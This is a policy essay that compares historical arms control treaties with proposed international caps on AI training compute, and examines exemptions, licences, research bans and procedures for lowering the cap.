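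According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2021), the number of American long-range missiles and bombers peaked at 2,268 in 1967 and then stayed between 1,875 and 2,200 until 1990, while the number of warheads they carried kept rising, to about 13,600 in 1987. The United States had started deploying MIRVs in 1970, two years before the agreement, so the freeze on launchers can't have caused the switch to them, but it left them as the main legal way to expand.

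Allowing modernisation created another gap. Both sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of their silos "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10–15%. If that limit applies to every dimension, a silo's volume can grow by about 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The two sides never agreed on a definition of a "heavy" missile.

Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency, argued in 1969 for a ban on MIRVs, warning that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The negotiators knew how to write such a ban. On the day they left MIRVs unrestricted, they signed a statement prohibiting defensive interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead.

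Henry Kissinger, who was President Nixon's national security adviser, later gave his reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only funded programme that could offset the Soviet build-up, that American officials doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten their own, and that the Soviets had ignored hints about a ban. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) finds the last reason disingenuous, since nobody should merely hint about something so important. Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that a ban on flight tests could have been monitored without inspectors, and that the real motive was to keep freedom of action. The claim about motive is persuasive, because Kissinger told senators in 1972 that confining the competition to technology gave America an advantage.

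That advantage didn't last, and the weapons the agreement left unlimited were in one way more dangerous than those it froze. Kieninger explains that a few accurate missiles, each carrying several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), could destroy many of the other side's missiles in their silos, which rewarded whoever fired first. Kissinger tried to get Soviet concessions on MIRVs in 1973 and 1974, without lasting success. The two countries did not sign a treaty limiting the total number of warheads until 1991.

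### Nuclear tests, 1974

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit was chosen more for political than for physical reasons. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls that the negotiators left the number to the Soviet and American leaders. He expected them to choose 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, and thought a one-megaton threshold would have been hard to defend to the rest of the world.

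The treaty limited the size of each test but not the number, although PNND's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* quotes a promise to keep tests to a minimum. It banned testing larger weapons at full yield, but not the weapons themselves. Its effect on warhead designs is hard to judge because the designs are secret. The Soviet Union probably tested close to the 150-kiloton limit, since American officials could hardly have suspected it of exceeding the limit otherwise.

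That suspicion became a long dispute. American scientists estimated Soviet yields from earthquake-like waves, using a relationship of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

where a depends on the rock around the test site. Suppose b is 0.75 and a is 0.3 higher at the Soviet site than at the American one. An analyst who uses the American value of a would then overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of almost 380.

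*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) concluded that American analysts had made this kind of mistake and wrongly accused the Soviets of cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) had treated Soviet violations as fact and used them to argue against signing agreements without much stricter verification. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, reported that seismic estimates weren't accurate enough to check compliance. The proposed alternative was to measure the shock wave in the ground near the explosion, which requires access to the other country's test site.

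Van der Vink and Paine argue that people who wanted to continue testing exaggerated the uncertainty and presented it as a fatal flaw. The two governments had planned for some uncertainty. According to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but not count as violations. Both countries observed the treaty for years without ratifying it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits joint verification experiments with making ratification possible in December 1990, more than 16 years after the leaders signed the treaty.

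Compute estimates could cause the same trouble, since an assumed utilisation rate would have given less than half of the measured total for *Thomson*. An error that large could make an honest developer look like a cheat or give a cheat an excuse. The history of the test ban suggests that the parties should agree on the measurement method and try it out together before anyone makes an accusation.

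### Missile defences, 1972 to 2002

The other agreement signed in May 1972, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, limited defences against long-range missiles. Its drafters did the most to anticipate new technology. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, later reduced to one, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. It defined a missile defence by its function, as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. It banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. It also barred each country from giving other missiles and radars, such as those designed to shoot down aircraft, the ability to counter strategic missiles.

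A treaty that defines weapons by function needs a way to recognise that function. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records a statement in which the American delegation listed observable signs of it, such as flying an interceptor against a target that moves like a strategic missile. Agreed Statement D, in the same document, covers future inventions. If either country created defences using "other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two would discuss specific limits in a standing commission and then agree on them by amending the treaty.

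Statement D required a discussion but did not make clear what the parties could do in the meantime. This mattered in the 1980s, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative began research on space-based defences. Most arms control specialists thought the ban on developing and testing space-based systems covered new technologies too, which made it illegal to test a laser weapon in space. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the text ambiguous at best and argued that developing and testing technologies from after 1972 was legal, which would allow the laser test. A clause on new AI methods would have the same weakness unless it stated whether those methods are legal before the parties reach agreement.

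The parties adapted the treaty more successfully to defences against shorter-range missiles, although they did not agree until 1997 on which of these defences it limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second were exempt if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors had the same limits on test targets and could not be based in space, but each country would judge for itself whether they complied with the treaty.

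The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that it hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue" states, and that the world had changed since the collapse of the Soviet Union. Better drafting of Statement D would hardly have prevented the withdrawal, because the United States now wanted to build the kind of defence the treaty was meant to prevent.

### What this suggests about AI

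Based on these cases, a treaty drafter can expect designs to cluster just below a limit and effort to shift to whatever the limit leaves out. The evidence for clustering comes mainly from the treaty cruisers. The evidence that effort shifts is stronger because it includes carriers, extra cruisers and MIRVs. None of this evidence shows how large the effects were, because nobody can observe the same navies and arsenals without the treaties.

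A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training would probably lead to many runs slightly below 10^24, making the largest new models similar in compute, though not necessarily in anything else. Carriers and MIRVs both existed when the negotiators signed, so a drafter trying to predict where the remaining effort would go can start from the alternatives that AI developers already use, such as longer inference, synthetic data, distillation and better algorithms. It is harder to predict whether these alternatives would be safer than what the cap forbids, and MIRVs show that they may not be.

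The most serious limit of the comparison is that AI models are software. A second battleship costs about as much as the first, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them like any other file. The Washington treaty listed what a navy had to remove from a condemned ship, including its guns, ammunition and machinery for turning the turrets, and allowed 18 months to finish scrapping it. But inspectors could never be sure that they had deleted every copy of an illegal AI model, so a compute cap depends much more on preventing violations.

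Software also changes faster than warships. The naval treaty assumed that a capital ship would last 20 years and scheduled a conference on technical developments eight years after it came into force. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 a year, one of the lower estimates, they would cut it by a factor of about 6,600 in eight years. An AI treaty could respond sooner if it let someone change the limit quickly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the head of a new international agency change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it.

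Training compute is also an input rather than a weapon. Yield is the force of the explosion itself, and tonnage describes the finished ship, which inspectors can still measure years later. Inspectors can't tell from a finished model how many operations went into training it, and two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. The closest parallel is the missile launcher, which stayed the same while the number of warheads it could fire multiplied. Finke similarly calls compute a proxy and suggests that treaties could one day restrict capabilities directly, such as the ability to replicate without human help. This would resemble the ABM Treaty, which defined the systems it covered by their function. But the other side can watch a missile test in the open sky, whereas a company can test a model's abilities inside its own data centre.

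The last difference is that governments ordered the warships and missiles, so the parties to those treaties were limiting their own purchases, whereas private companies train most of the leading AI models. A government that signed a cap on training would have to enforce it on those companies. They may be easier to control in some ways, since they have offices, customers and bank accounts that a court can reach. But a cap would cost them income, whereas the naval powers signed in 1922 largely to save money, so the companies would have a strong commercial motive to find whatever the cap doesn't count.

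## Exemptions, licences and research bans

A cap on its own allows every training method below the limit and none above it. The more detailed proposals also set rules on who needs permission below the limit, who may exceed it, what happens to existing models and which research is legal. These rules can affect variety more than the limit itself does. Suppose a hospital group wants to train a protein model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as ESM3 took. At MIRI's price, renting the chips would cost about $3 million. The MIRI draft forbids a run of that size, but officials could grant the hospital group an exemption. But if its researchers have invented a new training method, the same draft could stop them from using it even in a run a hundred times smaller.

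### Approval below the cap

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and either side can refuse or demand changes. Scher and colleagues name two grounds for refusal, insufficient access to the data and the use of a method that isn't on an approved list, but inspectors could also refuse for other reasons.

Once training has started, the treaty's technical body can examine intermediate versions of the model. It can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The body also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run. This suits a developer repeating a known method, but one trying an unfamiliar method is more likely to need a large change partway through, and would presumably have to seek approval again.

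The procedure is a heavier burden for small developers. Renting chips for a run just over 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000, and preparing the code and data for inspection could easily cost more. A company in France or India would also have to show its code to officials from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. Under the draft, inspectors can't take data away, but the technical body shares information about declared runs with both governments. A company that already owns a strong model can keep selling access to it without seeking approval for a training run, although inspectors would monitor its chips.

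### Exemptions for particular uses

The technical body can exempt activities from these rules. MIRI's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the head of the body may add others he or she considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. An exempt developer might get permission to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or a presumption that the technical body will approve a smaller run. That presumption might not help much, because the draft also requires the inspectors' approval and does not require them to follow the technical body's decision.

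The draft sets no standard of evidence for an exemption. A developer could train a general-purpose model partly on medical papers and call it medical technology, so officials would need some test of how narrow a model is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests one, though its purpose is to prevent models from automating AI research. A treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research, conditions that a protein model would easily meet.

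The test has limits because, as Scher acknowledges, nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A narrow model can also be dangerous, since one that designs useful proteins might also design toxic ones. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to test new models for dangerous abilities in specific fields.

Exemptions would probably preserve more variety in applications than in methods. Officials can write an exemption category for a familiar product, such as a self-driving car, much more easily than for an approach whose uses nobody knows yet. Exemptions would mainly benefit organisations with an obvious social purpose and enough money for a large training run. Hospitals in a country without frontier companies could apply on the same terms as American hospitals, but their government could vote on the decision only if it had a seat on the Executive Council.

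### Models from before the treaty

Under the MIRI draft, anyone may keep using a model from before the treaty, however much compute it took to train. This is partly because developers have published the weights of many such models, and Scher and colleagues don't think it is feasible to stop people from using them. They do think it is feasible to prevent large modifications, so they limit further training to 10^23 FLOP.

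Owners of large closed models gain the most from this clause. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty used a hundred times the compute allowed for a new one. Better methods would normally let newcomers make up that difference within a few years. But MIRI designed its research restrictions to prevent this kind of improvement, so if the restrictions work, the old model stays ahead. Its owner couldn't improve it much either, and would have to switch off any chips whose use the technical body couldn't verify.

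A known starting date would also give companies a reason to finish the largest run they can before it arrives. Aguirre's plan, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, avoids part of this problem. The American government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and only then discuss similar steps with other countries.

Small developers and states without frontier companies benefit from the clause mainly through open models. They can run these without paying the developer and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. For years after the treaty began, what they can build would therefore depend on which models the large companies happened to publish beforehand.

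### Banned research and permitted methods

The MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

A division of the technical body classifies work in these areas as "controlled" (legal but monitored) or "banned". Governments that sign may not fund, teach or publish banned research, and must prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. Research on specific applications remains legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

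The draft also includes a list of permitted methods for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI suggests that monitored runs could use methods that predate the treaty, and that inspectors would flag any newer method as a violation of the research restrictions. The treaty text is less strict, because the technical body can add methods to the list unless the United States or China vetoes them.

The research ban and the list bear more directly on lock-in than anything else in the draft. A cap alone sets the same limit for every method, but the list would let developers train a transformer with up to 10^24 FLOP while stopping an unlisted rival at 10^22. Some methods, like the transformer, gain most of their advantage at larger scales, so the rival might never get a chance to show that it is better. Neglected older methods, such as capsule networks, could still compete because they already exist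 and could go on the list. The list mainly affects methods that nobody has invented yet, and the research ban may prevent anyone from inventing them, even if the work needs only a few chips.

The restriction on chip design could also hold back alternatives to neural networks. If Hooker is right that neural networks succeeded partly because they suited the available hardware, a competing approach might need its own chip. Designing that chip could count as restricted research, which would leave researchers with hardware built for today's networks.

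Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it because they think the cap would otherwise lose its effect. The first of their three reasons is that gradual research progress at a factor of 3 a year would force inspectors to look for clusters a third as large each year.

MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. If the limit fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach the capacity of a single home computer in about three and a half to four and a half years. At a factor of 16 a year, it would take less than two. Governments would then have to monitor people's own computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

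Their second reason is that progress sometimes comes in jumps, with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The third is that an approach other than deep learning might succeed with far less compute. The draft therefore lets the parties restrict other approaches too, such as brain-inspired AI, if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. A cap alone might encourage researchers to explore such alternatives, but the parties could use this clause to forbid the most successful ones.

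The list of permitted methods is also easier to enforce than the ban. Many new methods need only a few chips, as Barnett found, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. But according to Scher, a secret laboratory that developed a new method on a few chips would want a large, monitored cluster to make full use of it, and inspectors who reviewed the training code there could discover the method.

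MIRI is right that, on most estimates of how fast methods improve, a fixed cap loses much of its effect within a few years. But the list could still include new methods. For example, the technical body could admit them for narrow uses and keep them out of general-purpose models. The parties could also lower the cap as methods improve, which would shrink every new model but leave researchers free to try different designs.

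The boundary of banned research is also hard to draw. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a method for machine translation, a specific application, and few people could have predicted what it would lead to. Scher doesn't try to settle which research a treaty should ban, and he warns that badly implemented restrictions could harm legitimate work. He guesses informally that making frontier AI research a crime would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. Some scientists working near an unclear boundary would probably avoid even research that the law allowed.

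These restrictions would again favour the owners of large pre-treaty models, since nobody could legally develop the methods that might let a smaller model overtake theirs. Scher also proposes securing the algorithms and data that AI companies hold today. Newcomers would then have to rely on public algorithms and data, which he thinks might be several months behind the frontier, and a research ban would leave them no legal way to close that gap.

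### Licences

The two plans with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's, also put conditions on some models below the cap. ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, proposes three licences, including a compute licence and a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants for the training licence would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks prove unacceptable.

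Whether a developer needs a training licence depends only on compute, so a protein model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need the same licence as a chatbot trained with the same amount. A new method might still make the licence harder to get, because a regulator may find it easier to approve a design whose risks it already understands.

Aguirre would also require developers to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, but his tiers depend mainly on whether a system is strong or weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence.

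| System | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, plus requirements such as a permanent off switch |
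| Above 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. AlphaFold and GPT-4 are both in the second tier, despite the huge difference in their training compute. AlphaFold is expert at its task but not general, and GPT-4 is general but, by Aguirre's standard, not expert.

These tiers encourage variety by leaving narrow systems almost unrestricted. His liability rules would do the same. Developers of AI that is general, capable and autonomous would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had done nothing wrong, whereas developers of narrow or passive systems could qualify for ordinary liability. The main weakness of the tiers is that a developer has to register a system that is strong in two respects before training it, but often can't know then how capable or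 general it will be. A compute threshold avoids this problem.

Small developers do well under both plans, because most of them will never train a model with 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre's plan, unlike MIRI's draft, would let a small country without frontier companies refuse an American or Chinese system, because a safety case would need approval from the national authorities wherever people could use the model. Owners of old models would have less security, because Keep the Future Human describes chips that need repeated permission to run, and a regulator could turn a model off by withholding that permission.

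### One consortium above the cap

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose letting only one international institution exceed the cap, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. The consortium would start with models of about GPT-4's level, look for designs that are safer and easier to understand, and build more capable ones only if these proved safe. *Taking control* (2023) makes a similar proposal and argues that the global cap would mean the consortium did not have to race anyone.

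Allowing only one institution to train models at a large scale might widen the range of methods in one respect. Hausenloy and colleagues think safer designs lose out in a competitive market because less cautious ones are more capable and sell better. An institution with no competitors would be free to work on safer designs. But it would also decide which ideas anyone tried at a large scale. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralisation could limit innovation and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, as a possible compromise, although this would make security and control harder.

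The main objection to exempting a joint consortium from the cap is that a system's danger doesn't depend on who trains it. The consortium shouldn't do a run just above the cap unless the run is known to be safe, and in that case governments will want to know why their own hospitals and universities can't do it too. Scher and colleagues reject joint projects of this kind for now, because they think nobody knows how to make advanced AI share human values, whether a company or an international body is in charge.

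The consortium could still reduce the risks from haste and poor security, which do depend on who trains a model. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the first half of the objection is stronger, because dozens of existing models took more compute than that, so a monopoly on slightly larger runs would be hard to justify on safety grounds. The second half matters more if the consortium trains models beyond today's frontier.

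Private companies would lose their lead in new training. States without frontier companies could gain the most, because Hausenloy and colleagues want members to share the benefits equally. These states are less certain to get access to the research itself, since the consortium would vet its results before sharing them, even with members.

### The hospital's application

| Regime | Who decides on a 3 × 10^24 FLOP protein model | Evidence | If the method is new |
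|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes, and inspectors from both countries | Code, data and a compute estimate; no stated standard for an exemption | Forbidden unless the technical body adds it to the list |
| *A Narrow Path* | The hospital, since no training licence is needed | None for a training licence | No change |
| Aguirre | The hospital for training; possibly national authorities for use | Possibly a safety case before use | No change, unless the model becomes more general or autonomous |
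| Consortium | The consortium, which would have to train the model itself | Its own safety checks before release | The consortium could try it at full scale, but the hospital couldn't |

The limit proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues applies to every kind of model, so their claim that narrow systems such as medical imaging would remain unaffected is true only below the cap. They expect the consortium to begin with scientific systems that extend AlphaFold's abilities, so it might train a protein model above the cap, but a hospital that needed one would have to wait for the consortium to do so. They also mention a "compute bank", through which the consortium could offer outsiders supervised computing power.

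Aguirre's compute total includes the compute used to train any AI model that helped prepare the data, which could surprise the hospital. If the hospital used GPT-4 to label its proteins, the total would rise above 10^25 FLOP and the hospital would have to register the run, unless people had significantly revised the labels.

Under the MIRI draft, the hospital could avoid asking for an exemption either by shrinking the run to below 10^24 FLOP or by taking a protein model from before the treaty and training it further with 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute it wanted. Both options would still need the inspectors' approval. If the inspectors worried about exposing patients' records, Scher and colleagues would let them review the data at the hospital's training site, with a log of who had looked at it.

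Neither option helps with a new method, because both runs are above 10^22 FLOP, where the list of permitted methods applies. The hospital could test its method in smaller runs, as long as the research was legal. The research would probably be legal if the method worked only on proteins, but the technical body could ban it if the method also greatly reduced the compute needed to train language models.

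## Lowering the limit after the treaty is signed

A hospital can plan a training run around a cap of 10^24 FLOP only if the cap doesn't change. But if the cap stays the same for long, legal models become steadily more capable, because better methods probably cut the compute needed for a given capability severalfold each year. Parties that want to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would have to lower the cap repeatedly. They could hardly negotiate a new treaty each time, and ordinary amendments are too slow. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, an amendment fails if a single country votes against it, and it takes effect only after every country that voted for it has ratified it.

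Drafters can avoid this by creating a faster procedure for changing the number than for changing the rest of the treaty. The table compares two draft AI treaties with three existing procedures. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its parties can tighten those limits by a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists, called schedules, of chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. The EU's AI Act is ordinary legislation, not a treaty, and its threshold only triggers duties, but the European Commission can change the number without a new law.

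| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft | Not stated | A conference of the parties, later perhaps an agency | Up to a year until the next conference | Not stated |
| MIRI draft | The head of the technical body | The technical body, under the Executive Council | Immediate in an emergency, otherwise no deadline | The United States or China |
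| Montreal Protocol adjustment | The parties, through the secretariat | A meeting of the parties | About 14 months in a typical case | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Any party | The Executive Council, or all parties if one objects | About a year, or 19 months in the 2019 case | One party can delay; more than a third of those voting can block |
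| AI Act threshold | The Commission | The Commission | Three to six months after the Commission's decision | The European Parliament or the Council of the EU |

### The two draft AI treaties

Under Miotti's draft, the parties would meet in Geneva a year after the treaty takes effect, and at least annually after that, to review the cap. He expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time, so the reviews are clearly meant to lower it. But his text includes no voting rule, and by default under international law, a change to a treaty binds only the countries that agree to it. One country could therefore accept a cap of 10^23 FLOP while its rival stayed at 10^24, though the first country would probably not tolerate the difference for long. Miotti would eventually hand the reviews to an international agency, but the parties would still have to negotiate its creation.

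Scher and colleagues designed the MIRI draft so that limits could be changed quickly. In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, could change the compute thresholds for 30 days, or longer if the Executive Council approves. The Director-General could also change the size of the largest cluster that anyone may run without monitoring and which research is banned. Because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could end an emergency reduction after 30 days by not approving an extension. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General could then issue the same reduction again.

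The wording on ordinary changes is ambiguous. One article has the technical body propose them, while another lets it make them itself, subject to a veto. A drafter should settle which applies, because a government may be undecided or busy with something else. Its inaction would let the cap keep falling under the veto rule, but would block a reduction that needed approval.

The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them, but its decisions need consensus, so one country could not by itself remove a Director-General who lowered the cap against its wishes. Countries outside the Council have much less influence. They may attend a review conference every three years and send recommendations, which the Council can ignore. A lower cap could prevent universities in one of these countries from training a model they had planned, even though the country had no vote on the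 decision.

The same draft lets the technical body test any model from a declared training run to find out whether the thresholds need to change. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly suggest using tests of a model's abilities to calibrate the compute threshold over time, though they don't trust the tests enough to let the results alone trigger a halt. Even if a test misses a dangerous ability, it can still show, for example, that this year's models do as well as last year's with a third of the compute.

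### Binding every party without ratification

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for lowering a limit quickly. Its parties can change a limit through an "adjustment", which can cover both the amount of a chemical that countries may produce or consume and the date by which they must cut it. The treaty text, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), requires six months' notice of a proposal and then every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, the parties can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification.

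The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). With the six months' notice, the process took 14 months, which is fast for an environmental treaty. But if methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3.6 in that time, so negotiators would have to set the limit for the methods they expected when the change took effect.

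The parties have used the procedure at seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. Each further cut was probably easier to accept because chemical companies could sell substitutes. Further cuts to a compute cap would be harder to accept, because developers would keep the capability they had but the gap between that and what they could build without the cap would grow every year.

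In the original text, also published by UNEP, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the biggest users the most power, and an amendment on UNEP's site replaced it with the two separate majorities. A compute treaty could copy either version. Weighting votes by computing capacity would give a near-veto to the countries that own most of the chips. Requiring separate majorities of countries with frontier AI companies and countries without them would give the second group a real say in how low the cap goes, which MIRI's Council does not. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept a rule that lets other countries outvote them on the cap.

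The parties can use adjustments only for chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which is slower because countries must ratify it. The parties adopted several adjustments and an amendment at one meeting in September 1997, according to a United Nations notice. A compute treaty with the same two procedures could lower its training cap within 14 months, but it might need years to add a limit on inference.

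### The chemical weapons schedules

In March 2018, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Novichoks weren't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, although a former Soviet chemist had published their structures years before. The schedules had not changed since the convention took effect in 1997, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022).

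Under the convention's procedure, a country proposes a change, and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, evaluates it within 60 days. The Executive Council then makes a recommendation within 90 days. If no country objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved, and it takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. The process takes about a year. If a country objects, the proposal goes to the yearly conference of all parties, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.

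*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes how countries first used the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for updating its list of chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok nerve agents in October 2018. Russia made its own proposal, with five elements, in November. In January 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the three countries' proposal by consensus but not Russia's, because members disagreed about whether the chemicals in the fifth element belonged on the list. Russia objected to the other proposal in April, so both went to the conference of member states. Russia dropped its fifth element in September, and the conference approved both proposals by consensus on 27 November. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, as the OPCW (2019) had announced.

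The process took 19 months from the first proposal and 27 from the attack. Russia couldn't block the change alone, but its objection delayed the decision until it had a version of its own proposal that everyone would accept. A country could bargain in the same way over a compute cap, for instance by holding up a reduction until the others agreed to exempt its companies. If methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about six in 19 months.

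The long delay before 2018 may be the more serious warning. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, partly to protect intelligence sources and to avoid advertising a new class of nerve agents. Secrecy could easily cause the same problem with AI. Suppose American intelligence discovers a training method that makes 10^23 FLOP as dangerous as 10^24 used to be. To persuade China that the cap must fall, the Americans might have to reveal that the method exists, and perhaps how it works. MIRI's emergency clause helps a little, since the Director-General could act before explaining why, but the explanation would be due within 30 days.

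The convention had a backstop for the years when its lists were out of date. Its general-purpose criterion bans the use of any chemical's toxicity to harm people, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule, so the Salisbury attack was illegal anyway. Miotti's ban on AGI and MIRI's ban on superintelligence could serve the same purpose, because both apply regardless of compute. They would be a weaker backstop, because two governments could argue for months about whether a model counts as AGI, whereas nobody doubts what a nerve agent does once a chemist has identified it.

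Countries still have to write treaty changes into national law, even when the changes bind every member automatically. Australia had its regulations ready on the day changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to a note from its foreign ministry (DFAT), *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. The same changes took effect in Canada eight months later, on 5 February 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021). If a compute cap were lowered, companies could use a gap like that to finish large training runs in the slower country.

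### The European Commission's power

The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given to it by the legislature. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the change, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither blocks it, the new threshold takes effect.

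Al Ramiah and colleagues present this EU procedure as a model for letting regulators revise thresholds quickly. It is the fastest existing procedure, mainly because a change takes effect unless opponents organise a majority against it, whereas most treaties require supporters to organise a majority for it. But it works because EU countries have already given the Commission this kind of authority and accept the rulings of a common court. The United States and China share no such institutions and are unlikely to create them for AI.

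A power to change the limit quickly may still go unused. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act has no automatic formula for updating its threshold. The paper also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to review the threshold periodically and raise it to 10^26 FLOP, whereas a treaty cap would have to be lowered.

### Flexibility and commitment

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos's 2001 article "Loosening the Ties that Bind" examines how much flexibility countries should build into treaties. In her model, governments can't tell when they sign how a treaty will distribute its benefits. If the terms are rigid and later events make them unfavorable to one government, it has to either accept a bad deal or leave. Planned renegotiation lets the parties learn from experience and rebalance the terms, but it takes resources. It is therefore worth more when the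 parties are very uncertain about how the treaty will work out, and less when they can't separate the treaty's effects from other events, since they then learn little by waiting.

Estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from almost nothing to more than a hundredfold a year, which is a strong reason to plan for revisions to a compute cap. But a single year of test results is hard to interpret, because a sudden improvement might come from a better algorithm, a model trained on the test questions, or one company copying another. Parties that revised the cap every few months would often be reacting to noise.

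Flexibility also affects whether anyone believes the limit will last. If the parties can easily raise the limit, companies have good reason to keep building data centres for training runs that are still illegal, and then to lobby for permission to use them. Only upward changes create this problem, which suggests making the limit easier to lower than to raise.

MIRI's draft does not really provide for lowering the cap outside emergencies, because the United States and China can each veto a change in either direction. This consensus rule protects the cap from short-term pressure to relax it, as Scher and colleagues point out, but it also makes the cap just as hard to lower. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and the United States concludes that 10^23 is the highest safe limit while China still prefers 10^24. The cap then stays at 10^24 and becomes less safe every year as methods improve.

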